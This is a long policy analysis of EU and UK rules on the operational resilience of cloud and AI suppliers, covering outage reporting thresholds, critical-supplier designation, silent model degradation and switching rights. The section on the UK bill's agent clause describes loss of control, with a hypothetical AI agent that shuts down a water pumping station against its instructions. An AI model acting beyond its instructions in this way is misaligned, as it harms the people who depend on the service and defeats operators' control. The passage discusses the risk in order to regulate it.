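The Critical Entities Resilience Directive, Directive (EU) 2022/2557, covers the resilience of essential services to non-cyber hazards. Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify the organisations it calls critical entities.

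The directive lists digital infrastructure among its sectors, but Article 8 exempts clouds and data centres, along with banks, from its resilience duties because other EU laws already cover them. If a member state identifies a small data centre as critical, the main effect is that it becomes an essential entity under NIS2 and faces stricter supervision.

The directive has more effect on the organisations that use AI. A hospital group or power company identified as critical must assess its risks within nine months of being told, and at least every four years after that. The assessment must consider how far the organisation depends on essential services from other sectors, including digital infrastructure. Article 13 also requires the organisation to take measures to recover from incidents, with due consideration of business continuity and "alternative supply chains".

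An incident under this directive is an event that disrupts, or could significantly disrupt, an essential service, even if no computer has malfunctioned. It would arguably include a power company's failure to balance its grid because its model provider had gone bankrupt or been ordered by a foreign government to stop. The directive does not apply to matters that NIS2 covers, so a regulator should use NIS2 for a cloud failure. For causes that NIS2 handles badly, this directive gives a regulator a better argument for requiring the user of the AI, but not its supplier, to arrange a substitute.

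Most of these duties are not yet in force for newly identified organisations. After identifying an organisation, a member state has a month to notify it, and most duties start ten months after the notification. If a government identified a water company on 17 July 2026 and notified it on 17 August, the company would have to complete its risk assessment by 17 May 2027 and meet the other duties from 17 June.

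### When a cloud outage must be reported

NIS2 requires organisations to report significant incidents in stages to a national authority or incident response team. Suppose a cloud provider becomes aware of one at 10 a.m. on Tuesday 2 March 2027.

| Report | Time limit | Latest date in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning, stating whether the provider suspects an attack or expects effects across borders | 24 hours | 10 a.m., Wednesday 3 March |
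| Notification, with a first assessment of severity and impact | 72 hours | 10 a.m., Friday 5 March |
| Final report, with the likely root cause and the remedies | One month after the notification | 5 April, if the provider sent the notification on 5 March |

If the incident is ongoing when the final report is due, the provider must send a progress report instead, then a final report within a month of dealing with the incident. Where appropriate, it must also tell customers whose service the incident is likely to affect.

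Article 7 of the implementing regulation defines a cloud outage as significant if the service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, however many people use it. A partial failure is also significant if availability is limited for more than an hour for more than 5% of the service's EU users, or for more than 1 million of them, whichever number is smaller.

For a service with 6 million EU users, the 5% limit is 300,000, so a 70-minute partial outage is reportable if it affects 350,000 people but not if it affects 250,000. A 50-minute partial outage is not reportable even if it affects all 6 million. The 5% limit equals the 1 million limit for a service with 20 million users. A service with 60 million users would have to report at 1 million, or about 1.7% of its users.

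Data centres have a stricter rule. Complete unavailability is reportable whatever its length, and limited availability is reportable after an hour, however many users are affected. Planned interruptions do not count for either kind of provider. Unplanned disruption caused by maintenance does count, so this exemption would not cover the fault that disrupted ChatGPT on 23 July 2026.

The three chatbot failures of 3 September 2026 began in mid-afternoon in most of the EU. Claude's lasted nearly three hours and Grok's about three and a half. If these services count as clouds, both failures passed the time limits, and only the number of EU users affected could have kept them below the reporting threshold. ChatGPT's failure is a closer case. OpenAI's routing error lasted 34 minutes, so if it made the service completely unavailable, it passed the 30-minute limit by four minutes and was reportable.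 If some users could still get answers, the one-hour test applied, and the result depends on when the outage ended. The regulation's recitals measure an outage until the service has returned to its earlier level, so the 1 hour 57 minutes in the status log is a better measure than OpenAI's 34 minutes.

A provider can influence whether it must report an outage by how it defines the "service". If each model is a separate service, the complete loss of one for 31 minutes must be reported, but if the whole API is one service, the same event is only a partial outage. Regulators should consider what customers can substitute, because a hospital whose tool works with only one model cannot switch to the provider's others.

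Counting users is easier than under the AI Act, because the implementing regulation counts both customers who have a contract with the provider and the people associated with business customers who use the service. This clearly includes a business customer's employees, but it is less clear whether it includes nurses who use the model through a product their hospital bought from that customer.

Size is still a crude measure of harm. If 100,000 hospital staff lost access for a whole day to a service with 6 million EU users, the outage would not meet the 5% test, because they make up only 1.7% of users. Article 3 of the regulation partly corrects for this. An incident is also significant if it has caused, or is capable of causing, a death, considerable damage to someone's health, or a direct loss to the provider of more than €500,000 or 5% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower. The words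 "capable of" are valuable because a provider that knows its model supports emergency care cannot wait to see whether a patient dies before treating an outage as significant.

These rules would produce many more reports than Article 73 of the AI Act, but the reports go to the authorities. Under NIS2, an authority can inform the public when this is in the public interest, but customers have no right to read the final report, so they may learn only what the provider chooses to tell them.

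In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single portal through which companies could file reports under NIS2, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive and several other laws, so that engineers wouldn't have to fill in several forms during an outage. In January 2026, it proposed amendments to NIS2, mainly to clarify its scope and make compliance cheaper. Neither proposal would set a maximum length for outages. Neither is binding until the Parliament and the Council adopt it, so a company should check the consolidated text of NIS2 before relying on either change.

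### The UK bill's progress and scope

The UK left the EU before the EU adopted NIS2 and still has the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which cover operators of essential services and some digital services, including cloud services. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would amend these regulations. According to Parliament's record, the bill entered the Commons on 12 November 2025 and had its second reading in the Lords on 14 July 2026.

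The bill had probably not become law by early December. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and on 28 November Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) described it as still progressing through Parliament. It becomes law only on Royal Assent, and many of its duties will also need further regulations before they take effect. British data centres should therefore treat the duties below as ones to prepare for rather than as current law.

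At the Lords second reading, the government said that data centres would be regulated as essential services if their rated IT load, the maximum power their computing equipment can draw, was above a threshold. The threshold is 1 megawatt for most data centres and 10 megawatts for those that a company runs only for its own IT. This should include almost any commercial AI site, since a rack of current AI chips can draw over 100 kilowatts and ten racks would reach the lower threshold.

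But electrical power, like training compute, is a poor guide to how much people depend on a site. The bill would cover a 100-megawatt site used only to train new models, even though a week-long outage there would not affect hospitals. It would leave out a half-megawatt server room that runs ambulance dispatch for a region. To address this, one peer proposed letting Ofcom, the communications regulator, bring in data centres of any size, according to amendment papers from UK Parliament. Ofcom would oversee the sector jointly with the technology secretary, according to a briefing on the bill from Comms Council UK (2026), a trade body.

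The bill would also cover large and medium-sized managed service providers, which run or support other organisations' IT. Ministers included them because they have deep access to their customers' systems. A company that only answers requests through an API would probably not qualify, because it doesn't manage anyone's IT. But the supplier of an AI agent that patches a hospital's servers could qualify. Peers considered limiting the definition to services with "privileged access", meaning the power to change a system's configuration, install software or exercise administrative control. Many agents would have such access, so their suppliers would be covered even under this narrower definition.

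This part of the bill excludes providers that public authorities manage or control. According to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)*, the reason given in committee was that the government's own cyber-security strategy already binds them. The exclusion could matter to hospitals that buy IT from a company that other public bodies control. The strategy may well protect those hospitals, but it is government policy, so ministers can change it without asking Parliament.

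The bill would require companies to file an initial report within 24 hours and a full one within 72. It has no equivalent of the EU's 30-minute and 5% tests. Companies would also have to report some incidents that have not yet caused serious disruption but are "capable of having" a significant impact. Baroness Neville-Jones proposed changing this to "likely to have". Her wording would spare companies a lot of paperwork but lose some of the most useful reports. If an engineer stops a faulty update seconds before it spreads to every region, the incident was capable of causing a national outage, even if one was never likely.

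Providers would also have to notify customers affected by significant incidents. This should give a hospital earlier warning than a public status page would, although the hospital would still have to work out what to switch to. Lincoln Jopp, a Conservative MP, asked in committee whether a hospital trust would have to file its own report when its managed service provider had already done so. The trust should file one if the incident seriously disrupted patient care, because only the hospital knows what happened on the wards, even if the provider can describe the fault.

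### Critical suppliers

The bill would let regulators designate a "critical supplier", much as the Treasury designates critical third parties in finance. A supplier could qualify if it directly supplies an essential service, depends on network and information systems to do so, and could cause disruption that significantly affects the economy or daily life. This power is the bill's best tool for regulating dependence on AI because the criteria include the effects of a supplier's failure.

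It also does not depend on a firm's size. In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026), the minister acknowledged that size is an imperfect proxy for risk and that the power could therefore reach smaller firms. Another speaker cited Cloudflare and Salesforce as companies that are important because of what they provide. The speech-to-text supplier with thirty staff could be a critical supplier to the health service if the hospitals could not quickly replace it.

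Designating a critical supplier would not by itself keep its service running. Written evidence to the Commons committee warned that critical suppliers would face designation "without corresponding baseline duties", and ranked an operational continuity requirement among its most urgent concerns. The criticism is fair, because the bill leaves the suppliers' duties largely to later regulations. Some duties would suit almost any critical supplier, such as a tested recovery plan and notice before it withdraws a product. Parliament could put those in the bill even if a chemical supplier and a model provider otherwise need different rules. MPs also discussed capping the number of essential services that one supplier could serve, which would limit dependence more directly.

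The word "directly" limits which suppliers regulators can designate. A model provider that sells its API to a grid operator is a direct supplier. If the operator instead buys a balancing tool from a software company that uses the model, the software company is the direct supplier and the model provider is an indirect one. Regulators could designate the software company, but it does not control the model.

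### AI developers and the clause on AI agents

Ministers at first resisted putting AI into the bill. In the Commons committee, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, shared MPs' concerns about the risks of AI systems but did not accept amendments that would have added AI to the reporting rules. His reason, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*, was that the bill did not specify any risk factors for reporting. That makes sense for incidents, since a regulator needs to know about a blackout whatever caused it. But it does not justify leaving out AI developers, because the bill does specify which kinds of company have duties.

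The government changed its position in the autumn. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement of 12 October, Narayan (2026) told MPs that ministers were considering how the bill could protect essential services against "AI cyber and loss of control risks". Loss of control here means an AI agent acting beyond its instructions. His examples were reporting near misses, reducing AI-driven risk across organisations and learning from incidents. Separately, officials were planning how the government should respond when an agent causes serious harm.

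The government tabled its amendment a week later, and the Lords agreed it on 26 October. Telecompaper reports that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow, so the clause's practical effect depends on rules ministers have not yet made.

Whether those rules could bind model developers is disputed. On a narrow reading, they would apply only to essential services and the other organisations that the bill already regulates. Narayan's promise to consult "the operators who would need to deliver" the proposals supports this reading. A water company, for example, would have to control and monitor the agents it uses, and the developer would deal only with the company's questions.

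Smith reads the bill the opposite way in an opinion article. She argues that if an energy company or data centre uses a model, both the model and its developer could fall within the bill as critical suppliers, even if the company built its system on an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The government could then require the developer to test the model and impose sanctions if it refused.

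Smith is probably right about developers that sell directly to essential services. Powers to inspect companies and make them test AI models would achieve little if they covered only water companies, which cannot test someone else's model in any depth. Her reading is weaker for open-weight models. A developer that put a model online two years ago may not know that an energy company uses it, and this is hard to call direct supply. If the developer went out of business, the downloaded copy would still work. Whether her reading holds for a model reached through another company's cloud or product may depend on how the new regulations define a supplier.

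Smith objects that such powers could delay Britain's access to new models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The figures come from before the clause had any effect, so they can't show what it would do. A late release is less harmful than the loss of a model already in use, since nobody depends on the new model yet. But if the rules led a developer to leave the British market, its existing customers would face the kind of interruption the bill is supposed to prevent. Regulations under the clause should therefore require notice before a developer withdraws.

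Other proposals went further than the government's. Lord Clement-Jones wanted to give the AI Security Institute powers to set standards, inspect companies and enforce the rules, according to UK Parliament's list of amendments. MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to ‘hostile states’ face UK block* (2026) describes a proposal to make regulated AI services prove that they can neither conduct nor support attacks on critical infrastructure, though few developers of good coding models could honestly prove this.

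The agent clause would cover only some of the ways AI can interrupt an essential service. Suppose a water company uses an AI agent to schedule its pumps. If the agent shuts down a pumping station against its instructions and thousands of homes lose water, that is both an incident and a loss of control. If an engineer stops the agent in time, that is the kind of near miss that ministers want companies to report. But if the model provider's servers fail and the agent stops responding, the same homes lose water without anyone losing control of an AI system. The company and its regulator must then rely on the bill's ordinary rules about incidents and suppliers.

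## Applying financial regulators' oversight of critical suppliers

The law protects banks better than water companies against the failure of an AI supplier. Financial regulators in the EU and the UK can directly oversee some of the suppliers that banks depend on and ask how they would recover from a failure. But these regulators have not yet designated any company whose main business is AI models. Their rules are also easier to apply to a service that stops than to one that keeps running but gives worse answers.

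### Why finance has the most developed rules

Banks pay each other all day, so a bank that can't send payments leaves others short of money. Customers who can't reach their accounts may also lose confidence in their bank, even if it is solvent. Governments therefore supervised banks long before banks moved to the cloud, and supervisors could make every bank disclose its suppliers.

Few other parts of the economy have that information. After Microsoft's outage in November 2026, the MP Chi Onwurah complained that the UK government could not tell her committee how much it spent on IT or with which suppliers, according to UK Parliament's *Committee Chair comments on ongoing Microsoft Outlook outages* (2026).

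AI is increasing financial firms' dependence on outside suppliers. According to Wraight, these suppliers now provide just over half of UK financial firms' most important AI systems, up from 35% in 2024. Critical third-party dependencies are a high or severe concern for 40% of firms, and firms expect that share to reach 63% within three years. European Central Bank research, described in EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), found that the same technology can expose firms to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks.

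UK rules also require each bank to identify its important business services, set an "impact tolerance" for each, and stay within that tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. An impact tolerance is the most disruption a service can suffer before it causes intolerable harm, so it is similar to the tolerable outage. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, has imposed similar requirements since January 2025. But no bank can check whether its cloud provider has enough spare capacity to serve all its customers in an emergency, a gap that oversight of suppliers is meant to fill.

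### How the EU chooses critical suppliers

Article 28 of DORA requires every financial firm to keep a register of its contracts for information and communication technology (ICT) and to mark those that support critical or important functions. For those functions, the register also covers subcontractors on which the service effectively depends. If a bank buys a fraud-detection tool that runs on a hosted model, the model's developer should appear in the register, even though the bank has no contract with it. A hospital that buys a letter-drafting tool has no equivalent duty.

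Three EU authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, combine the registers and assess suppliers against the four criteria in Article 31:

- **Effect of failure:** what a large-scale failure would do to the stability, continuity or quality of financial services.
- **Importance of the customers:** whether systemically important firms rely on the supplier.
- **Reliance for critical functions:** how far those functions ultimately depend on the same supplier, directly or through subcontractors.
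- **Substitutability:** whether real alternatives exist, and how hard it would be to move data and work to them.

The third criterion matters most for AI. Suppose 200 banks buy fraud-detection tools from three software companies, all of which use the same model. Each bank sees a contract with a small software company, and the model's developer sees three customers. Only someone who combines the registers can see that all 200 depend on one model.

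A supplier that the authorities consider critical can respond before they decide whether to designate it, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), which announced the first list. A supplier left off the list can apply to be added. A designated supplier based outside the EU must set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months, or financial firms are no longer allowed to use it. This rule could greatly affect an American AI company.

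The authorities designated 19 suppliers on 18 November 2025. They must update the list every year, but a Reuters report from October 2026 still gave the number as 19 (Seers and Howcroft, 2026, *Europe’s financial regulators query Google over cloud outage that hit banks*). Anyone applying DORA should check for a newer list.

### What the lead overseer can enforce

One of the three authorities becomes the supplier's lead overseer. It can demand documents, investigate, inspect premises and issue recommendations, including on how to avoid single points of failure. *DORA*, a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, adds that the overseer will examine the supplier's procedures for incident reporting, subcontracting and security.

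The supplier has 60 days to say that it will follow a recommendation or explain why it won't. If it gives no good explanation, the lead overseer can disclose that publicly.

DORA also allows daily penalties of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. A company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion averages €100 million a day, so its maximum penalty is €1 million a day, or about €182 million over six months. That is roughly 0.5% of its annual turnover, while the AI Act's maximum for model providers is 3%.

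The penalties don't enforce recommendations, which is a more serious limitation than their size. They only enforce requests for information, investigations, inspections and reports on what the supplier has done about a recommendation. A supplier could let the inspectors in, report truthfully that it has decided against a recommended second power supply, and pay no penalty.

As a last resort, national supervisors can require banks to suspend their use of a supplier's service or end the contract. Article 42 gives them this power, though Morgan Lewis attributes it to the EU authorities. A supervisor must first consider whether suspension would endanger the bank's operations, and must give the bank time to use its exit plan.

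The threat of suspension is credible if banks can easily replace the supplier. Otherwise, suspension would cause the disruption that DORA is meant to prevent, and the supplier knows this. The power is therefore weakest against suppliers with no real substitutes, although a lack of substitutes is one reason for designating them as critical.

### How the UK regime differs

In the UK, the Treasury chooses the suppliers, generally on the regulators' recommendation. Under section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the test is whether disruption to a supplier's services could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system. The Treasury must consider how material the services are to essential activities, and the number and type of firms that use them. The test isn't limited to technology services, as DORA's is.

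The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers) and the FCA then oversee the supplier jointly. Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* sets out the six fundamental rules it must follow:

1. Conduct its business with integrity.
2. Act with due skill, care and diligence.
3. Act prudently.
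4. Have effective risk strategies and risk management systems.
5. Organise and control its affairs responsibly and effectively.
6. Be open and cooperative with the regulators, and tell them what they would reasonably expect to know.

The first five mainly cover "systemic third party services", meaning those whose failure could threaten the financial system. The sixth covers everything the supplier does. If a bank buys ten products from a designated cloud company, the detailed rules may therefore cover only three of them.

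The regulators' operational requirements are more specific. Within 12 months of designation, a supplier must map the people, technology and subcontractors behind each systemic service, and the connections between them. It must set a maximum tolerable level of disruption for each service, test regularly whether it can stay within that level in severe scenarios, and rehearse its incident plans with customers. It must also report serious incidents to the regulators and the affected firms, and keep reporting until after it has resolved them. As under NIS2, the supplier sets its own limit, but here a regulator that knows what the banks need can challenge that limit.

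UK sanctions differ from the EU's. Regulators can publicly censure a supplier and restrict or prohibit its services to financial firms, but they cannot fine it under this regime. A ban has the same weakness as DORA's last resort. Angus McFadyen of Pinsent Masons describes designated suppliers as "under oversight, not supervision". Banks remain fully responsible for their own arrangements.

### Who the regulators have designated

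The UK rules took effect on 1 January 2025 but applied to no one until 13 July 2026, when the Treasury's designation of four cloud companies took effect. The Treasury announced five more designations on 17 November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

| Main business | EU, November 2025 | UK, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and business software | AWS, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP | AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle |
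| Data centres and networks | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Equinix, InterXion, Orange | None |
| IT services | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, Tata Consultancy Services | None |
| Financial data, software and payments | Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk | BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge, Form3 |
| AI models | None | None |

Five companies are on both the UK and EU lists. The UK regulators and EU authorities have agreed to coordinate their oversight and share information to avoid duplicating work, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026).

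Form3 is an interesting choice for designation because it runs its payment service on several clouds at once. This reduces Form3's dependence on any one cloud, but not banks' dependence on Form3. The Treasury stresses that designation implies no judgement on a supplier's quality or reliability, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

### The London outage of October 2026

Google Cloud's London region had a major outage on 20 October 2026, fourteen weeks after the first UK designations took effect. In its incident report, Google Cloud (2026) traced the outage to one data centre's power supply.

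The site normally draws electricity from two cables, A and B. A generator test on 14 October had revealed problems, so engineers had opened the circuit breaker on B for repairs, leaving the site on A alone. At 6:53 a.m. a fault in an underground cable outside the site cut off A.

The emergency generators should have started automatically, but the controller measured voltage on the outer side of B's open breaker, where the cable was still live. It therefore detected a healthy supply and never sent the start signal. The backup controller ran the same logic and used the same sensors. Staff tried to transfer the load remotely, but the controller blocked that too. The batteries had run out by 7:00.

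Staff restored power to the data halls from a standby supply at 8:20 a.m. As in the AWS outage a year earlier, fixing the original fault did not end the interruption. Storage devices had lost power abruptly, so engineers held back other services until they had checked the data. Google says the outage ended at 1:08 p.m., after 6 hours and 8 minutes.

A Google region consists of several zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. Only one of London's three zones lost power, but customers' work moved to the other two all at once and overloaded them. Some central systems also kept sending requests to the zone that was down. One database service took up to 95 minutes to start switching some customers to a backup.

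Google says that customers who kept everything in the failed zone lost service by design, since they were responsible for arranging a backup elsewhere. That is a fair answer to those customers, but others had arranged a backup and found that the remaining zones lacked the capacity to run it. A bank can rehearse its own move to another zone but can't rehearse every other customer moving at the same time, so a regulator could require Google to test whether its zones can handle a simultaneous move.

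During a Google Cloud outage in the UK, Revolut, a digital bank with about 13 million UK customers, had problems with logins, card payments and cash withdrawals. Lloyds and HSBC were also affected. *Google Cloud outage in UK eases after impacting digital banks*, a Reuters report published by KSL, also mentions user complaints about NHS England and Royal Mail, though Royal Mail said deliveries continued normally. The affected Google Cloud products included Vertex AI Workbench, which customers use to develop AI models.

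### What regulators have done since

The FCA contacted Google and the affected firms on the day of the outage. The European Banking Authority asked Google for information, according to Seers and Howcroft. Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA and the Bank of England about the scale of the disruption, any financial harm and their response. Neither the FCA nor the Bank is known to have published a reply or taken action against Google.

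On 24 November, UK regulators asked for views on how to recover the cost of overseeing critical third parties, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). Two days later, the Bank of England said recent Google and Microsoft outages showed why financial firms should not rely too heavily on one supplier, according to a Chinese-language Eastmoney newsflash, *英国央行：近期微软和谷歌的服务中断凸显了金融机构不能过度依赖单一供应商的重要性* (2026).

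The outage is evidence of how detailed the mapping and testing must be. A map that listed two controllers would have omitted the shared logic that made the second one useless. It is too early to call the outage a failure of the UK regime, because Google's map of its systemic services is not due until July 2027 and no regulator could have inspected every electrical controller in fourteen weeks.

The incident also raises a question about communication, which the UK rules require to be timely. Google created the entry on its status page at 9:35 a.m., more than two and a half hours after the power failed. It may have told banks sooner by other means, but it has promised to develop automatic alerts for such incidents.

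Google has also corrected the controllers and set itself a deadline of 15 November for checking similar sites worldwide. Ordinarily, customers would have to rely on Google's own account of this work. The regulators can now ask for the test results. Whether they do so will be a better measure of the regime than whether another outage occurs.

### Should regulators designate AI companies?

The Treasury designated Google and Microsoft as cloud suppliers, though both also make AI models. UK oversight covers only their systemic services, so it doesn't automatically extend to every model they sell. OpenAI and Anthropic are on neither list.

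In its January 2026 report, the Treasury Committee criticised the government's slow progress and wanted it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to City AM's *UK financial system exposed to ‘serious harm’ from AI risks*. The government has since designated the cloud providers. In July, the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, welcomed those designations but was more cautious about AI companies, saying that "there may come a time" to consider them.

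The best argument for designation is that banks can't oversee their AI suppliers themselves. In the 2026 survey, 77% of firms reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they had built, more than three times the share that reported it for suppliers' systems. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from legal theory in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. They argue that regulation assumes a firm understands and controls the risks it creates, but that with AI, companies further up the supply chain have much of the knowledge and control. Microsoft funded their research, and a cloud company that regulators already oversee might like them to oversee model developers too, but the argument is still sound.

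The Mills Review, an independent review for the FCA, expects much of the critical infrastructure of financial services to run on AI by 2030. It asked the FCA's board to consider closer coordination between the critical third parties regime and the rules on firms' resilience.

The Treasury wants to designate only a small number of suppliers whose failure could harm the wider financial sector. The public figures don't yet show that any model developer meets that test. Firms rated only about 7% of their AI systems as highly important in 2026, down from 16% in 2024, although the number of such systems rose. The market for models was also less concentrated than the market for cloud services. In 2024 the top three suppliers in each market accounted for 44% of the model providers that firms named and 73% of the cloud providers, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights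 on use of AI* (2024). Like the 2026 figure for cloud services, these shares don't measure the harm a failure would do.

Existing designations may also indirectly cover some use of AI models. If a bank uses a model through a designated cloud company, and the regulators treat that product as a systemic service, the cloud company must manage its dependence on the model's developer. That duty would not help a bank that buys directly from the developer.

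Morgan Lewis expects designated suppliers to argue that direct oversight should give their customers some assurance. If banks accepted that argument too readily, they might check their suppliers less and favour the designated ones, which would increase concentration.

The case for designating a particular AI company is not yet proven, but regulators have strong reasons to investigate. EU authorities can already search the registers for models that support many banks' critical functions. UK regulators will get similar evidence from 18 March 2027, when new rules on reporting incidents and third parties take effect. If the evidence shows that losing one model would force several large banks to stop an important service, the Treasury should not need to wait for an outage before designating the model's supplier.

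### When a model fails without stopping

Designation would be most useful if regulators also knew what kind of failure to look for. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that resilience rules focus on outages, but an AI model can fail while remaining available. In what Shelby calls silent degradation, the model still answers on time and in the expected format, but more of its answers are wrong. This can happen when customers start to differ from those in the training data, or when the provider changes the model without notice.

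His example is a credit-scoring model at a firm that gradually starts serving a new group of customers. The model scores every application promptly and all its availability measures look normal, but its decisions become less and less accurate for the new group. This decline would never breach a tolerance measured only in hours of downtime.

Suppose a bank handles 2,000 loan applications a day, and a model update raises the share it wrongly refuses from 2% to 7%. The bank then wrongly refuses 100 more people every day, or 3,000 in a 30-day month, even though the service has no outages. By comparison, a four-hour outage would delay some applications until the evening.

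Shelby proposes that firms extend their impact tolerances to cover correctness, and decide in advance how inaccurate a model may become before they treat it as failed. They would need to monitor the model's inputs, test it regularly on questions with known answers, and switch to a fallback when it crosses the limit. The bank in the example could run the same 400 test applications every morning. The model would wrongly refuse about 8 of them before the update and about 28 after it, so the bank could notice the problem on the first day.

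A firm must be able to use the fallback in its plan. Shelby describes a firm that replaces its rules for spotting suspicious payments with an AI model and then scraps the old rules. If the model degrades, the firm has nothing to go back to, even if its plan lists a fallback.

Shelby is right about the danger, but the existing rules cover more of it than he suggests.

| Rule | How it could apply to a degraded model | Weakness |
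|---|---|---|
| UK impact tolerances | A firm must measure disruption by time and by any other relevant measure, which could include wrong decisions | The firm chooses the other measures |
| DORA's contract rules | For critical functions, contracts must set performance targets and require notice of developments that could materially affect the service | A bank must negotiate targets for accuracy, not just availability |
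| The PRA's principles on model risk | Banks should monitor how well their models perform, including models from suppliers | They cover only some banks |
| Incident reporting | A sudden fault that corrupts results could qualify | A slow decline may never look like an incident |
| Oversight of critical suppliers | A designated supplier must manage changes to its systemic services | No AI model company is designated |

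A UK bank that measured only downtime for an automated lending service would probably be misapplying the rules, because the length of an interruption is a poor measure of the harm the service can do. A supervisor could challenge the bank without any new law. The same is true of an EU bank whose contract promised 99.9% availability but did not cover accuracy.

Detecting the failure is harder. In the 2026 survey, 54% of firms reported difficulty applying model risk principles to suppliers' models, making it the most commonly named governance difficulty. Shelby accepts that his proposal works best for models a firm hosts or can observe closely. A bank that uses a model through an API may not know that the provider has changed it, and its 400 test applications will catch only errors that affect those applications.

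The clearest gap is in incident reporting. DORA defines an ICT-related incident as an unplanned event, or a series of linked events, that compromises the security of a firm's systems and harms its data or services. A faulty update that corrupted a bank's results might fit this definition, but a model that becomes slightly less accurate each week because the bank's customers have changed probably would not. Several banks could therefore notice and correct the same decline in the same model without reporting it, leaving their supervisors with no reason to connect the cases.

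## Planning for exit, switching and a provider's insolvency

A bank may want to change supplier because its model has started giving worse answers, or may have to because the supplier has run out of money. EU law gives cloud customers a right to leave in an orderly way over a few months, but does little for them if the supplier suddenly shuts down. In the insolvencies so far, customers had time to move mostly when somebody paid to keep the machines running.

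### What a customer needs in order to leave

A hospital that wants to replace its letter-drafting tool needs a copy of its records and several things that other companies control. One is a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights using a customer's own examples, usually on the provider's machines.

| What the customer needs | Who usually controls it | Likely difficulty |
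|---|---|---|
| Data | Application company or cloud provider | Large archives take time to copy and convert |
| Prompts and settings | Customer and application company | They suit the habits of one model |
| Fine-tuned weights | Model provider | They work only with the original model |
| Encryption keys | Cloud provider, unless the customer keeps its own | Without them, copied data is unreadable |
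| Spare capacity elsewhere | A rival provider | Other customers may want it on the same day |
| Time to validate a replacement | Customer | The experts who must check it already have full-time jobs |

Exporting the data does not preserve what a proprietary model does. The export contains the model's inputs and outputs, but the provider keeps the weights that turned one into the other. Suppose the hospital exports 50,000 consultation notes with the letters the old model wrote from them. It could fine-tune another model on these pairs, and the new letters might look much the same. But staff had learned to check the old model's letters for missing dose changes, which it sometimes left out. The new model might get doses right but confuse two drugs with similar names, and nobody is checking for that.

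The hospital therefore has to test the replacement before relying on it, as Claudia Koon Ghee Wee points out in *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?* (Internet Policy Review, 2026). If doctors check 600 trial letters at five minutes each, the work takes 50 hours, or five weeks for two doctors who can each spare five hours a week.

A customer that uses an open-weight model can switch providers much more easily, because it can run the same weights on another company's machines. It still needs the keys, the capacity and some testing.

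### Whether the Data Act covers hosted models

The EU's Data Act, Regulation (EU) 2023/2854, has given customers of "data processing services" a right to switch providers since September 2025. The Act defines these services much as NIS2 defines a cloud service.

In *The EU Data Act and Generative AI*, the lawyer Ian Gauci places business APIs inside the definition and ordinary consumer chatbots probably outside it, much as under NIS2. The European Commission's non-binding guidance also excludes music streaming, because the listener pays for music rather than computing. *data processing service*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, likewise excludes services that provide only a function made possible by data processing.

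Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* describes the definition as contested, particularly over whether to look at the underlying infrastructure or at what the customer receives. Gauci's reading is still better for ordinary business APIs, because recital 81, like its NIS2 counterpart, expressly includes software as a service.

The right belongs to whoever has the contract. The company that makes the letter-drafting tool can probably use this right against the model provider. The hospital can use it against that company only if the tool is itself a data processing service, which is doubtful if the hospital simply receives drafts. A public hospital should write its exit rights into the contract when it buys the tool.

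### How long switching takes

A provider may require at most two months' notice before the switch begins. The transition must take no more than 30 calendar days, during which the provider must keep the service running, give reasonable help and warn of known risks to continuity. If 30 days is technically unfeasible, the provider must say so within 14 working days of the request, justify the claim and propose a period of up to seven months. The customer can extend the transition once, for as long as it thinks appropriate.

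| Step | Limit | Date if the customer gives notice on 1 February 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | At most 2 months | Ends by 1 April |
| Normal transition | At most 30 days | Ends by 1 May |
| Transition if 30 days is unfeasible | At most 7 months | Ends by 1 November |
| Further time to retrieve data | At least 30 days | Until at least 31 May, or 1 December after the longer transition |

These periods suit a planned exit. A hospital that needs five weeks to validate a new model can use its right to extend, and can run the old and new tools side by side.

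The switching rules don't help in a sudden failure. Suppose the hospital can tolerate a four-hour outage before serious harm begins. The normal transition can take up to 720 hours, and the provider can demand up to two months' notice from the customer before it starts. The rules do not require a provider to give any notice before it shuts down.

From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching. Until then, they can recover only the costs directly linked to it. The ban covers fees for transferring data out, which have discouraged many customers from leaving, but not the normal price of the service or a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early. Greenberg Traurig notes that it is unclear whether the Act allows customers to end such a contract early or only to move their data.

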